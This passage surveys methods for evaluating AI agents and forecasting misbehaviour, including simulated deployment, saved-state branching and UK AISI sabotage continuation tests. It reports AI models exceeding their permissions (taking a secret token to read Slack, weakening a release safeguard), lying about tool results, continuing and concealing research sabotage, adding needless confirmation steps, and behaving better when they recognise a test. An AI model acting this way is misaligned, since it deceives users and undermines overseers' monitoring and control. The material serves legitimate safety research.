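ADWM estimates performance by averaging over 32 or 64 simulated runs. In step 3, it also favours observations after which the tested LLM assigns high probability to its own later actions. A real environment does not do this, since its response to an action cannot depend on what the agent will do next.

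Liu and colleagues tested ADWM on HotpotQA (questions that require several documents), ScienceWorld (simulated school experiments), ALFWorld and WebShop. They made five versions of each agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of its actions with random ones, and compared the estimates with real runs. The two ALFWorld agents come from different stages of training:

| Task | Agent's own actions: real score | Agent's own actions: estimate | All random: real score | All random: estimate |
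|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.065 | 0.364 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.141 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.478 |
| ALFWorld, earlier agent | 0.153 | 0.554 | 0.000 | 0.541 |
| ALFWorld, later agent | 0.250 | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.778 |
| WebShop | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.032 | 0.458 |

The estimates are far too high. Random actions never completed an ALFWorld task, yet ADWM's estimate for them was 0.778 in the later agent's simulation. The researchers showed the simulator successful runs five times as often as they occurred in the recordings, and they took the highest score at any point in a simulated run as that run's result. Both choices may have raised the estimates.

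ADWM did better at ranking. Its rank correlations with the real scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.90, but five of the six comparisons included only five versions. The 95% interval for the lowest correlation runs from −0.91 to 1.00. Ranking agents by how randomly they act is also easy. Another estimator reached about 0.9 on every task only because its formula lowered the estimate as randomness increased. When Liu and colleagues removed this effect, its average correlation fell to 0.10. A developer usually chooses between two competent agents, which is a harder problem.

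Training the simulator took 30 to 90 minutes per task on one graphics processor. Estimating the performance of five versions of an agent then took 15 to 45 minutes, while real runs took 10 to 40 minutes per version. The savings would be larger where real actions cost money or can do damage. But the method requires access to the tested model's internals. An evaluator also needs some real rollouts to check the estimates, because the simulator's training errors did not reliably predict their accuracy.

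### Branching from a saved state

Like the correct-and-rerun check, branching restores a saved state and lets the agent run to the end, but nobody has to write a corrected action. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the chance of success from that point, $V(\hat{h}_t)$. The drop caused by step $t$ is

$$D_t = V(\hat{h}_t) - V(\hat{h}_{t+1})$$

In a failed run, the drops in the agent's chance of success at each step add up to its chance at the start. Suppose the file-copying agent begins with a 60% chance. The chance falls to 20% after the faulty `cp` call, to 10% when the agent repeats the call, and to zero when it stops and reports success. The first call accounts for 40 of the 60 percentage points lost.

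Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, applied it to coding agents that fix faults in real software. They re-executed the commands of each failed run in a fresh copy of the environment and saved its state every five or ten steps. They then searched for the decisive step:

1. Run eight continuations from each saved state.
2. Where success falls by at least 25 points between two neighbouring states, test the state halfway between them. Repeat until the fall lies between consecutive steps.
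3. Increase the number of continuations on both sides of the largest fall to 32.
4. Find the point of no return, the earliest step from which the upper 95% limit on the chance of success stays below 15%.

The main agent used Qwen3.6-27B. In 47 failed runs, the decisive step typically came 28% of the way through, and in 35 of them it came at or before the agent's first edit. In most decisive steps, the agent only read something. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program, and success fell from 9 of 32 continuations to none. In 30 of the 47 runs, however, no single step accounted for half of the loss in success.

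Only seven of 188 answers from four LLM judges named the decisive step. At 64 of 95 steps that judges had marked as the first mistake, the measured chance of success did not fall. Some of this disagreement comes from measurement error. With 16 continuations on each side, a small drop can easily be missed, and in simulations based on the measured curves, the procedure itself found the correct decisive step only 28% of the time. The point of no return is more reliable, since finding it does not require choosing between several similar drops.

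Each failed run took an average of 331 continuations. Systems such as *DeltaBox* (2026) make saving and restoring states faster, but the agent must still complete every continuation. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) collects training data with less computation. It restores one state, compares three possible decisions and follows each with the model's most probable actions. Any difference in outcome comes from the decision, but one continuation per decision does not show how often each would succeed when the agent's later actions vary.

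The restored state must match the original in every respect that affects the agent. For customer-service tests, *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) saves the conversation, the agent's notes, the tools' databases and the step counters. The evaluator can then change the user's next message, for example by supplying a missing insurance number. Shen and colleagues could reproduce only 70 of 94 runs exactly, because the others printed values that changed each time. Saving can itself affect the outcome. *Planarian* (2026) warns that it may change the timing of a video game, and includes a control that saves states without restoring them.

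Branching, like resampling a single step, misses a mistake that the agent always makes. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) explains that the chance of success at a state is the average over the actions the agent might take there, so it already includes the harm from that mistake. Branching also cannot find a decisive step in a task that the agent never solves.

Continuations from one saved state share the same earlier steps, so they can't replace independent rollouts. On the task extract-elf in *Returning to Development States* (2026), restoring a midpoint rescued 67% of failed runs, while fresh attempts succeeded 38% of the time. But across the five tasks in the main comparison, fresh attempts solved more than restoring did with the same amount of computation.

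### Which methods would catch a false report

Suppose the file-copying agent makes the faulty `cp` call in half of its runs. In 40% of those runs, it tells the user after reading the error message that the backup is complete, although the folder is empty. A fifth of all its runs therefore end in a false report.

| Method | What the agent receives after the faulty call | Would it catch the false report? |
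|---|---|---|
| Fixed-prefix test | The reference action and its result | No |
| Importance weighting | Nothing, because the agent does not act | Only if a recorded run contains such a report |
| Semi-online, GUIEvalKit | The reference action and its result | No |
| Semi-online, UI-S1 | Nothing, because the test stops | No, it records only the wrong call |
| Pseudo-simulation, adapted | An error message prepared in advance | Yes, if the evaluator prepared this history |
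| Learned simulator | A predicted result | Only if it predicts the error and keeps track of the empty folder |
| Branching | The real error message | Yes, if the branch starts before the call or just after it |
| Full rollout | The real error message | Yes, in about a fifth of runs |

In every case, the evaluator must compare the agent's message with the contents of the folder. ADWM would be poorly suited to this, because it estimates only a score and represents results as numbers that a person cannot read.

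Importance weighting would give an erratic estimate. Suppose the recorded agent makes the faulty call in 10% of runs and then falsely reports success 5% of the time, so one run in 200 contains a false report. If the two agents otherwise behave alike, such a run gets a weight of $5 \times 8 = 40$. With 200 recorded runs, one false report gives the correct estimate of 20%, and two give 40%. The recordings have a 37% chance of containing none, which would make the estimate zero.

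Branching is especially useful when the mistake that leads to a false report is rare. If the agent made the faulty call in only 1% of its runs, an evaluator would need about 750 full rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing one false report. Six continuations from a state saved just after the call would give the same chance. To estimate how often false reports occur in ordinary use, the evaluator also needs the probability of the call, and can measure it by repeatedly sampling the agent's action at step 2.

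## Forecasting misbehaviour from recorded conversations

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. Most safety tests can't measure this, because testers choose prompts likely to cause trouble. A model that fails on 10% of such prompts may fail in only one ordinary conversation in 10,000. Recorded conversations are a more representative sample. The developer can cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. In this fixed-prefix test, a grader looks for misbehaviour instead of comparing the reply with a reference answer.

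OpenAI calls its version of this method Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested it on GPT-5 series models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). The method grew out of the "production evaluations" that three of them published in December 2025 and uses slightly refined versions of their categories of misalignment.

### The procedure

To forecast the behaviour of a new model X from the traffic of an earlier model Y, the developer takes five steps:

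1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have X write the next reply in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Write a fixed grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs.
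5. After releasing X, apply the same grading prompts to its real conversations and compare the rates.

Let $r_c(X \to Y)$ be the share of simulated replies that show misbehaviour $c$ when X continues conversations from Y, and let $r_c(X)$ be the share of replies in X's real traffic that show it. $r_c(X \to Y)$ is the forecast of $r_c(X)$.

A reply includes everything the model does before the user's next message. In a simple chat, a reply is one piece of text. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers, so the method ranges from a single-step test to a partial rollout. If the last message in the prefix is the request to copy two files, the new agent carries out the whole task in its reply. The test can then catch a false report that the backup is complete, if the tools return realistic results.

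The fifth step makes the forecast checkable, but the same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome. If it misses a kind of deception in both, the forecast will look accurate. The graders for misaligned behaviour also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and may miss deception that this reasoning does not reveal.

### Forecasts for three releases

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to train on their data. They left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files.

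The researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, and nine concern misaligned behaviour, such as lying about a tool's results. They forecast the rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before its release in March 2026, then replaced them in April after improving the simulation. Nobody on the team had yet looked at the outcomes, so the final forecasts were still blind.

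One point of comparison was a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI had results on these prompts for nine of the content categories, which gives 27 changes across the three releases. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall:

| Size of the change in the real rate | Cases | Deployment Simulation | Difficult prompts |
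|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |

Deployment Simulation's advantage on large changes rests on few cases. The two methods differed in only five of the 13, and Deployment Simulation was right in all five. Three of these concerned extremism, where none of the models failed on any difficult prompt, so the prompts gave no prediction, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without the extremism cases, Deployment Simulation was right in nine of ten and the difficult prompts in seven.

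The simulation also estimates actual rates. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The results for GPT-5.4 include some much better and much worse forecasts, shown here per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
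|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low. It predicted that the behaviour would become much rarer than in GPT-5.2, but the behaviour became three times as common.

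Overall, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same. They were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. The median error was a factor of about 1.5 for both methods, and the largest was a factor of 21 for the simulation and 5 for the assumption of no change.

The simulation was closer to the real rate than an assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine where it changed less. However, a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change. The comparison on large changes also favours the simulation, because it includes only categories where the assumption of no change was wrong by at least that factor.

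A single category can determine which method scores better overall, because the scoring rule gives more weight to common behaviours. If the fabricated facts category were excluded, the simulation would have had the better average. The simulation also appeared slightly better before the researchers found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for that category as 74 instead of 267.7. One release with 20 categories is too little evidence to settle which method forecasts rates better.

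Williams and colleagues also audited conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. Their audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found nothing new. They conclude that no new kind of misalignment occurred in more than about 0.003% of the conversations, a rate at which it would have appeared about 20 times in their sample of 700,000. This conclusion assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times or more. The researchers acknowledge that calculator hacking, a single and fairly common behaviour, is limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

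### Errors from the prefixes and from the environment

A forecast can be wrong because the old model's conversations differ from those the new model will have, or because the simulation doesn't behave like the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then simulated it on prefixes from its own conversations. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate splits into two factors:

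$$\frac{r_c(X \to Y)}{r_c(X)} = \frac{r_c(X \to Y)}{r_c(X \to X)} \times \frac{r_c(X \to X)}{r_c(X)}$$

The first factor is the prefix error, where the two rates use the same model and simulation and differ only in the source of the conversations. The second is the environment error, where the conversations come from the same model's traffic, so the two rates should agree if the simulation is faithful.

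The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software in the product, which they have since fixed. Tools are another likely cause, since web pages and other outside data change. Calculator hacking may be especially sensitive to such differences because it depends on how the model uses its browser.

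The two errors can also cancel out. If old prefixes halve the estimated rate and an unfaithful environment doubles it, the forecast will be right, but the next one may be badly wrong if the errors no longer cancel.

A developer can measure the environment error before a release by simulating the old model on its own conversations. One could then try to correct the forecast for the new model:

$$r_c(X \to Y) \times \frac{r_c(Y)}{r_c(Y \to Y)}$$

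The correction works only if the environment distorts both models' behaviour by the same factor. The published rates for nine content categories suggest that it often does not. The correction would have raised the GPT-5.4 harassment forecast from 36.5 to 54, much closer to the true rate of 63.4. For non-violent wrongdoing, it would have lowered the forecast from 12.0, which was close to the true rate of 11.4, to 8.0. In all, it would have improved four forecasts and worsened four.

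The prefix error is small, perhaps because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related models with many of the same users, and because a new user message gives a chat model a fresh task or a correction. The experiments on inserted errors found that a model's history can strongly affect its next answer, but they changed the history deliberately. The result may not hold for long agent runs, where most of the history consists of the agent's own actions.

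Prefixes can go out of date even if the model stays the same. In most categories, the misbehaviour rate varied more while one model was in use than between successive models, although OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those periods. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest sampling only the most recent conversations.

### Whether the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use. OpenAI noted in March 2026 that this awareness had already affected the results of some alignment tests.

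Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways. They showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test or a real conversation. They also searched the tested model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for any reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor it, which they call metagaming. GPT-5.2 wrote the replies in every condition:

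| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classed as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The second row gives the range for alignment tests only, because the researchers found no such statements in tests of ability. Conventional tests were easy to recognise from their format, such as exam questions or a request to write a file called `solution.py`. The real conversations that the model mistook for tests mostly came from users who were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

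These figures show that simulated conversations lack the obvious signs of a test. They are weaker evidence that a model could not tell simulated conversations from real ones, because the model classified one transcript at a time and did not compare real and simulated versions. The other two measures count only what a model writes in its reasoning.

The experiment also used GPT-5.2's own conversations as prefixes. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from a different model, and the new model may detect that it didn't write them (prefill awareness).

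### Simulated tools for coding agents

Coding agents are harder to simulate because their tools read and change files, websites and company systems. These have usually changed since the recorded conversation. Letting an unreleased agent use the live versions could cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues had another LLM write the tool results and tested this simulator on about 120,000 internal tasks from OpenAI employees who used the coding agent Codex. They gave the simulator four aids:

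- the original run, so that the same call can return the same result, including a temporary failure
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can execute commands
- a searchable database of tool calls and results from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

If the new agent makes the faulty `cp` call from the file-copying example, the simulator can run it on the copied files and return the real error message. But if the agent sends an email, the simulator has to generate a plausible response.

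To test realism, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same prefix with two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without the four aids, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had used AI agents to improve the prompts for the simulator and the judge over eight rounds.

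This result applies to one judge, and a stronger one might find differences. It is also an average over all tasks. The original run helps the simulator most when the new agent takes nearly the same path as the old one. When the new agent does something different, the simulator has less information to work from, but those are the cases where new kinds of misbehaviour are likely to arise.

As a more direct check, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks and compared the misbehaviour rates with those in the original runs. The rates were close, but OpenAI describes them as only just within the margin of error.

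### Use before later releases

OpenAI used the method before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the method "still experimental" and warns of significant biases, because the simulated rates for GPT-5.4 differed from those in its real ChatGPT traffic. On internal coding tasks, GPT-5.5 appeared slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, but nearly all the difference was in minor misbehaviour. About 0.01% of both models' runs contained an action that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

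OpenAI learned more from grouping the flagged runs than from the overall rates. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, and started making changes when the user had only asked a question. A developer can act on findings like these even if the estimated rates are somewhat wrong.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger comparison, in which OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. If the tasks are independent, the 95% interval for this reduction is about 30% to 69%. However, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

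In one case flagged as serious, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without the user's permission. In another, Astra changed a safeguard that allowed only the main version of some code to go live, so that it could release an unreviewed version.

Evaluation awareness may explain some of Astra's improvement over Sol. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, though the last figure is not directly comparable because several other models produced that traffic. After OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes awareness a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because a model can recognise a test without its reasoning showing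 it.

The simulation was also somewhat less convincing than before. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. The drop may be due to a better judge rather than a worse simulator.

The monitor may miss more misbehaviour in Astra than in Sol, because it relies on the chain of thought and OpenAI reports that Astra's contains less incriminating information. Some of the reduction could therefore reflect less revealing reasoning. This is a greater concern for concealed doubts than for deleted data, because deleting data leaves evidence in the agent's actions.

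### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Researchers outside an AI company usually can't see its users' conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public dataset, as a substitute. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and the users agreed to have their conversations published with identifying details removed.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. Their estimates of misbehaviour rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

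*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Estimates this rough can separate a common problem from a very rare one but can't detect a doubling of the rate. Testing GPT-5.1 on WildChat conversations still revealed calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the earlier replies.

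Outside evaluators often can't see a model's chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, as one might expect, since the model is hiding uncertainty that its reasoning expresses.

WildChat is a poor source of prefixes for agents. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large in the six categories most relevant to agents as in the others. This is hard to reconcile with the average of 3.6, because they are six of the eight misalignment categories. The two figures were probably averaged differently, and a few extreme errors may have inflated the larger one.

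A public dataset also lets researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-risk conversations. For these models, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.97. This is surprising because most WildChat conversations are harmless. Both tests may mainly measure general quality, such as how often a model makes things up. GPT-5.4 might also favour OpenAI's models, although an older OpenAI model gave almost the same ranking when used as the judge.

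### Rare events and situations missing from the recordings

Even a large sample of ordinary conversations contains few rare events. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A simulation of one million conversations has a 10% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in ten million. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30 million conversations.

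A result of zero also doesn't rule out considerable harm. Neither Astra nor Sol received a flag at the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. With 54,218 tasks, the true rate for either model could still be as high as one in 18,000 at 95% confidence, or about 55 cases in a million similar tasks.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it. Suppose the agent can make payments in 1% of conversations, and it pays the wrong person in one in 10,000 of those. An evaluator would need about three million ordinary conversations for a 95% chance of seeing this error at least once, but only 30,000 if they all involved payments. Multiplying the observed rate by 1% then gives the rate across all traffic. However, the evaluator has to know in advance which conversations are risky, and random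 sampling was meant to avoid that requirement.

People may also use a new model differently. If it writes better code, they may give it longer tasks and more access to their systems. Old conversations contain few such requests, so a larger sample of them does not help much. The forecasts for the GPT-5 series worked across fairly similar models, and the researchers warn against assuming that the forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in capabilities.

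Users also react to the model's replies. If a new model flatters a user's mistaken belief, the user may become more convinced and ask for more support. A test that stops after one reply misses this. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those results concern average rates, which a rare spiral that develops over 20 messages would hardly affect.

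Developers can simulate whole runs to explore such paths, but they cannot learn from synthetic runs how often people will take those paths. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents with synthetic tool results before customers use them. A batch of 100 trajectories takes under ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls and a faulty software configuration. Nubank uses the tests to find problems and choose between versions, but bases its release decisions on results with real customers.

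Evaluators have to create dangerous situations that rarely occur in ordinary traffic. According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, AISI gave the model difficult hacking exercises in which it seemed to have internet access by accident. Other models simulated all the tools. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, such as trying to insert harmful code into public software. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, it did so in two of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so these rates may not apply to real systems. They also don't measure how often such a situation would arise, which recorded traffic can help estimate.

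## Testing whether a model continues misbehaviour already begun

Ordinary runs may never reach the point where a model would misbehave. In a continuation evaluation, the evaluator places the model partway through a trajectory in which misbehaviour has already begun and observes whether the model continues it. This resembles branching from a saved state, except that the tested model usually did not write the earlier steps.

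### A sabotage study with both kinds of test

AI companies increasingly use their own models for research, including safety research. A model that secretly did this work badly could make its successors less safe, and the damage might be hard to notice. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026) tested four Claude models for such sabotage, first with full rollouts and then with continuations.

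The 297 scenarios place the tested model in the role of a research agent inside an AI company. They differ in the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the work would threaten the tested model's continued operation. The purpose might be to make a model less inclined to preserve itself, and the method might be to write training examples, summarise experiments or choose a monitor for live traffic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built an earlier set of scenarios in a similar way in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. In the 297 scenarios, a second model simulated the results of the agent's tool calls.

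In the unprompted test, the model completes a task without human help. It has chances to do the work badly, but its history contains no sabotage. In the continuation test, a separate model writes realistic trajectories whose reasoning and actions show an intent to sabotage the research. The researchers cut these at various points and give the first part of each to the tested model as its own history. They check whether the model exposes and corrects the sabotage or actively continues it.

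| Model | Unprompted sabotage | Actively continued sabotage | Output hid the reasoning, among continued cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | None | 7% | 65% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | None | 4% | 8% |
| Opus 4.6 | None | 3% | 5% |
| Opus 4.7 Preview | None | 0% | No cases |

The last column covers cases in which the model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless. If the same shares held for all continued cases, Mythos Preview concealed sabotage after about 4.6% of the histories, compared with 0.3% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.15% for Opus 4.6. AISI does not know what causes the difference. The inserted reasoning may have included plans for concealment, which a more capable model might carry out more faithfully.

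Mythos Preview may still have behaved badly in the remaining 93% of its runs, because a model can stop sabotaging but leave the earlier damage in place without telling anyone.

The rate can also change during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives 12% for an earlier checkpoint and 7% for a later one. That drop is larger than the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6.

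### What zero observed cases can rule out

A model with a small chance of sabotage may show none in a test. If it sabotages each task independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no sabotage in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

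AISI's summary of the study gives the number of scenarios but not the number of runs. With one run per scenario, $n$ is 297 and the upper limit on the sabotage rate is 1%. At that rate, a company that gave the model 10,000 similar tasks would see about 100 cases of sabotage. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs with no sabotage.

As with success rates, adding new scenarios helps more than repeating the same ones. Running each of the 297 scenarios ten times would reduce the limit to 0.1% for those scenarios, but the limit for new scenarios of the same kind could stay near 1%. It could be even higher, because many of the scenarios share a purpose or a method.

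The limit also assumes that the grader finds every case. If it finds only a share $d$ of them, the limit becomes about $3/(nd)$, so a grader that misses half of all sabotage doubles the limit from 1% to 2%. In the earlier study, Souly and colleagues had trouble tuning their grader because they had no confirmed sabotage to tune it on. People reviewed some of the runs it flagged and found only false alarms, but reviewing flagged runs cannot reveal sabotage that the grader missed. An evaluator could estimate $d$ by running the grader on the trajectories written for the continuation test, although artificial sabotage may be easier to spot than real sabotage.

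No number of test runs can rule out the possibility that a model sabotages only when it is confident it won't be caught. Evaluation awareness may also have affected the results, since all four models could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked.

Opus 4.7 Preview's zero in the continuation test is also limited by the number of runs, which can be roughly estimated from the other published percentages. The 5% reported for Opus 4.6's concealed cases requires at least 19 continued cases, since one in 18 would round to 6%. If these 19 made up about 3% of its runs, there were at least 540 runs. With 540 independent runs, Opus 4.7 Preview's true continuation rate could be as high as 0.6%, and the four-point gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 would have a margin of error of about ±2.6 points. The true margins are probably wider, because prefixes cut from the same trajectory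 share a task and a plan.

The zero may also reflect caution during a test. In the paper behind AISI's summary, Kirk, Souly and colleagues report that Opus 4.7 Preview showed notably more unprompted awareness of being tested.

### Why 7% is not the rate of starting sabotage

The 7% applies only to tasks in which sabotage has already begun. Let $s$ be the chance that a model starts sabotage in a task with a clean history, $q$ the share of its tasks in which it inherits a history containing sabotage, and $c$ the chance that it then continues. The share of all tasks in which it commits sabotage is

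$$(1-q)\,s + q\,c$$

The unprompted test estimates $s$ and the continuation test estimates $c$, but neither measures $q$. If Mythos Preview never starts sabotage and inherits it in one task in 1,000, it commits sabotage in seven tasks in 100,000. If it never inherits any, the 7% continuation rate has no effect on the total.

The 7% figure may also be a poor guide to how often the model would continue sabotage it had started itself, because in the test another model took the first step. Whatever led the model to start would probably still be present at the second step, so it might continue far more often.

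AISI gives two reasons for running the test anyway. Companies may use several models on one project, so a model could take over work that another had begun to sabotage, and the new model should then find and correct the damage. A model that continues sabotage may also be more likely to start it in situations that the unprompted test does not cover, though AISI describes this link as unclear.

None of the four models started any sabotage, so they provide no evidence about whether models that start sabotage more often also continue it more often. Researchers could test this by training models to sabotage research at several known rates and measuring how often each one continues sabotage already begun. Models trained to sabotage might still behave differently from models that developed the habit by accident.

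A model might continue sabotage without any aim of its own, because models tend to repeat patterns in their history, including their own errors (self-conditioning). To separate this explanation from intent, an evaluator could run a control that replaces the sabotage in the same histories with honest mistakes of equal severity. If the model also continued those mistakes 7% of the time, the sabotage result would be evidence of carelessness more than of intent.

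Anthropic was disappointed that Mythos Preview was more susceptible to this kind of inserted history, but called it "a fairly narrow weakness" in a model that had otherwise improved. It pointed out that Mythos Preview was better than its predecessors at resisting inserted text that encouraged ordinary misuse, such as help with weapons.

The result may also depend on which model generated the prefix, as an experiment in the same system card suggests. Anthropic collected real coding sessions in which Opus 4.6 or a version of Mythos Preview had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. It cut each session just before the destructive action and sampled one new action from each model. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 on both models' sessions, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model's sessions were used. AISI's four models all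 continued trajectories from a separate model, and the gaps between them might have been different with prefixes from another model.

### Later models

AISI repeated both tests on Claude Opus 5 before its release in July 2026, using new methods to make the environment more realistic. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Opus 5 did not sabotage research in the unprompted test and rarely continued sabotage in the continuation test. It mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8% of unprompted runs and 2.8% of continuations. But when asked to tell real sessions from imitations, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7. The model's failure to mention a test is therefore only weak evidence that it believed the work was real.

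Anthropic also runs its own broader test. An investigator model inserts complete harmful turns into a conversation as if the tested model had written them, and a judge scores how concerning the tested model's later behaviour is. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to inserted text than Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model was slightly more susceptible to full inserted turns than Opus 5, but less susceptible than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. These scores reflect severity as well as frequency, so they are not comparable with AISI's percentages.

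Such comparisons may become harder for outside evaluators to make. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported in September 2026 that AISI had not received the newest model before its release. Since Opus 4.6, most outside users have also been unable to insert an unfinished turn for a Claude model to complete, though they can still insert finished turns.

### Whether the model knows that it did not write the history

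A continuation evaluation presents another model's words as the tested model's own. If the model notices, it may reject the earlier sabotage because it sees that someone inserted it, and not because it would have stopped by itself. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, define prefill awareness as the ability to distinguish inserted or altered assistant text from text that the model produced in the current interaction. They measure it in two ways:

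- **Detection:** when asked, the model correctly identifies text that someone else inserted.
- **Resistance:** the model's continuation moves away from the inserted text and back towards its usual behaviour, whether or not it mentions the insertion.

A model may reject harmful text because it is harmful, so the rejection doesn't show whether the model noticed who wrote it. Wang and colleagues therefore tested trivial preferences, such as whether a model prefers independent or blockbuster games. They wrote 1,527 questions, asked each in seven wordings, and kept only those that the tested model always answered the same way.

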